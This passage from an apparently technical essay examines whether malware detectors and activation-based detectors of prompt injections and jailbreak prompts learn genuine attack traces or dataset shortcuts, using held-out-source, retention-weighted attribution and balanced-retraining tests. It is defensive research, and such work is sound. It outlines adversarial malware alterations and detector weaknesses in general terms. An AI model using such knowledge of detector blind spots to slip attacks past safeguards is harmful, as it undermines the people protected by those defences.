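| Part of the file that the attack changed | Adversarial samples in retraining | Vflooder files caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
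| No retraining | – | 1 |
| Enlarged DOS header | 5 | 10 |
| Unused space between sections | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless content at the end | 36 | 10 |
| Existing bytes in the DOS header | 2 | 4 |
| New space before a section, with harmless content | 49 | 4 |

The ten test files were real, later members of the family, and none of these attacks had modified them. A rule that flags an enlarged DOS header would not have caught them unless they had one. Training on adversarial samples can evidently change how a detector classifies malware without the attack's trace, as EXE-scanner's results on unmodified malware also suggested.

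But the retrained detectors also raised more false alarms. When retrained on samples from all the attacks together, they had false positive rates above 10% for three of the families, while the original detector stayed below 1%. A detector that flags more files of every kind will also catch more new malware. To see how much of the gain comes from learning rather than from flagging more files, one could lower the original detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the retrained one, and then compare recall. One could also retrain on the same ordinary files without the adversarial samples. The Vflooder results rest on ten files, so a few lucky or unlucky scores noticeably change them.

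Rullo's own method creates artificial points in the network's internal representation, between goodware and the new family, and labels them harmful, without altering any program. The resulting detectors had not trained on any attack, yet they caught 1,886 of 1,961 (96%) adversarial samples made to evade the original MalConv. So high recall on an attack family is weak evidence that a detector learned that family's trace. However, these detectors had false positive rates of 1% to 8%, and the samples only had to score below 0.5 on the original detector, so a modest shift in scores may have been enough to catch many of them.

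Rullo also notes that EXE-scanner was tested on samples from the same attacks it was trained on, so its performance on other attacks is unknown. He wrongly says the same of Lucas and colleagues, who did report results on transfer between attacks.

### Holding out a whole source

The fourth test checks whether a detector has learned to recognise a collection of files. The researcher trains the detector without one collection, applies the attack to malware from that collection, and measures recall. If recall stays high, the detector can't have relied on peculiarities of the other collections. If recall falls sharply even though the new samples carry the same trace, the trace alone was not enough for detection. EXE-scanner underwent an accidental version of this test on later files and failed almost completely.

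The test needs to measure recall on unmodified malware from the same collection for comparison. If that recall falls just as far, the new programs are just unfamiliar to the detector, and we can learn little about the attack from the result.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the test to detectors of malicious prompts, including prompt injections and attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The detectors were logistic regressions on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The first test was the usual one, on held-back prompts from the same datasets used for training. Fomin then tested the detectors on each dataset in turn after training them on all the others.

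| Language model | Area under the curve (AUC), same datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Much as with EXE-scanner, a prompt's label could often be predicted from its source. The held-out test used 17 datasets, after Fomin merged a small dataset into a larger related one. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the results, because accuracy on one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts also fell, from 94.5% to 69.1%, when that dataset was left out of training.

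Part of the drop in AUC may come from detectors scoring on different scales. A different detector scores each held-out dataset, and Fomin pools all the scores to compute a single AUC. If one detector scores everything a little higher than another, harmless prompts from one dataset can outrank malicious prompts from another, even if each detector ranks its own dataset well. The best thresholds did vary widely between the detectors.

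### Using the held-out results to correct an explanation

Fomin then used the held-out training runs to find out which features to distrust. For this he needed features with some meaning, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a detector trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, the feature's retention is

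$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.25. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and found that 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. That share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Fomin multiplied the usual attribution for a linear detector, the feature's value times its weight, by the feature's retention, which pushes suspected shortcuts down the ranking. The top 20 features changed for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and their replacements averaged 0.990. The result shows that an ordinary attribution ranking can be full of features whose importance depends on one dataset. It doesn't show that the new explanations are better, because the multiplication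 almost guarantees that difference in retention.

Removing the 14 shortcuts gave the most useful result for attack traces. AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test. This shows the redundancy problem from the restoration test in real data. A detector can perform almost as well after every feature on a correct list of suspicious features is removed.

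Removing more of the signals that identify a dataset doesn't necessarily improve detection. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the signals that identified the datasets also identified attacks.

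A sound feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that detects those attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is held out. The same would happen to a malware detector's ransomware feature if one collection supplied all the ransomware. Holding out a source works best when several sources cover the same kinds of harm.

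### Making the alteration uninformative

The fifth test retrains the detector on data in which the trace no longer predicts the label. For every altered malware file in the training data, the researcher adds a goodware file altered in the same way, so the added sections are equally common in both classes. Suppose the invented detector then flags only 2% of goodware with added sections, down from 31%. The conclusion depends on its recall on adversarial samples, which was 95% before retraining.

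| | Before balancing | After, if recall holds | After, if recall collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on unaltered goodware | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| False positives on altered goodware | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Recall on adversarial samples | 95% | 93% | 45% |

If the new detector's recall holds, the malware's own features are enough to catch nearly all the samples. The old detector was flagging harmless programs for their sections unnecessarily, and the new one should replace it. Claim 4 may still be true of the old detector, which may have relied completely on the sections because they were easiest to learn. Only the restoration test can settle whether it did.

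If recall collapses, the old detector probably relied heavily on the sections. The new detector trained on the same malware, so it could have found any good rule the old one had that didn't involve the trace. This is fairly strong support for claim 4. Before accepting the claim, the researcher should train a third detector with the same number of extra goodware files, unaltered. More goodware in the training data tends to lower all the scores, which could reduce recall even if the balancing had no effect.

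Even after a collapse, a security company could reasonably keep the old rule. Out of 100 adversarial samples, the new detector misses 55 and the old one misses only five. If few harmless programs have that many sections, the old rule adds perhaps 0.15 points to the false positive rate. The company would have to accept that the rule will fail once attackers learn to hide malware without adding sections.

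The 2% needs checking on different goodware, because results on one set of harmless samples may not hold on another. Shire and Kim retrained their prompt-injection detectors with 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless test prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. Its F1 score on the ordinary test data stayed at 0.99, so that data would not have revealed the problem. Varying the number of new prompts from 100 to 419 made no clear difference on the public collections.

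The detector had apparently learned to recognise the new harmless prompts and kept its old rule for everything else. Similarly, if all the altered goodware in training comes from one Windows installation, a detector can learn that extra sections are harmless in Microsoft's files and suspicious elsewhere. The test should therefore use altered goodware from a source that supplied none of the altered goodware in training.

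The alteration also has to be the same for both classes. Lucas and colleagues had a pool of about 31,000 goodware and 70,000 malware training files to alter, so alteration alone did not reveal the label, whereas it did for EXE-scanner. But adversarial training normally alters each file to push it towards the wrong label, so malware gets bytes that look harmless and goodware gets bytes that look malicious. A detector could learn to treat harmless-looking added bytes as a sign of malware and malicious-looking ones as a sign of goodware, and be right every time. For a balanced test, goodware should get the same content that the attack added to malware, in the same place and amount.
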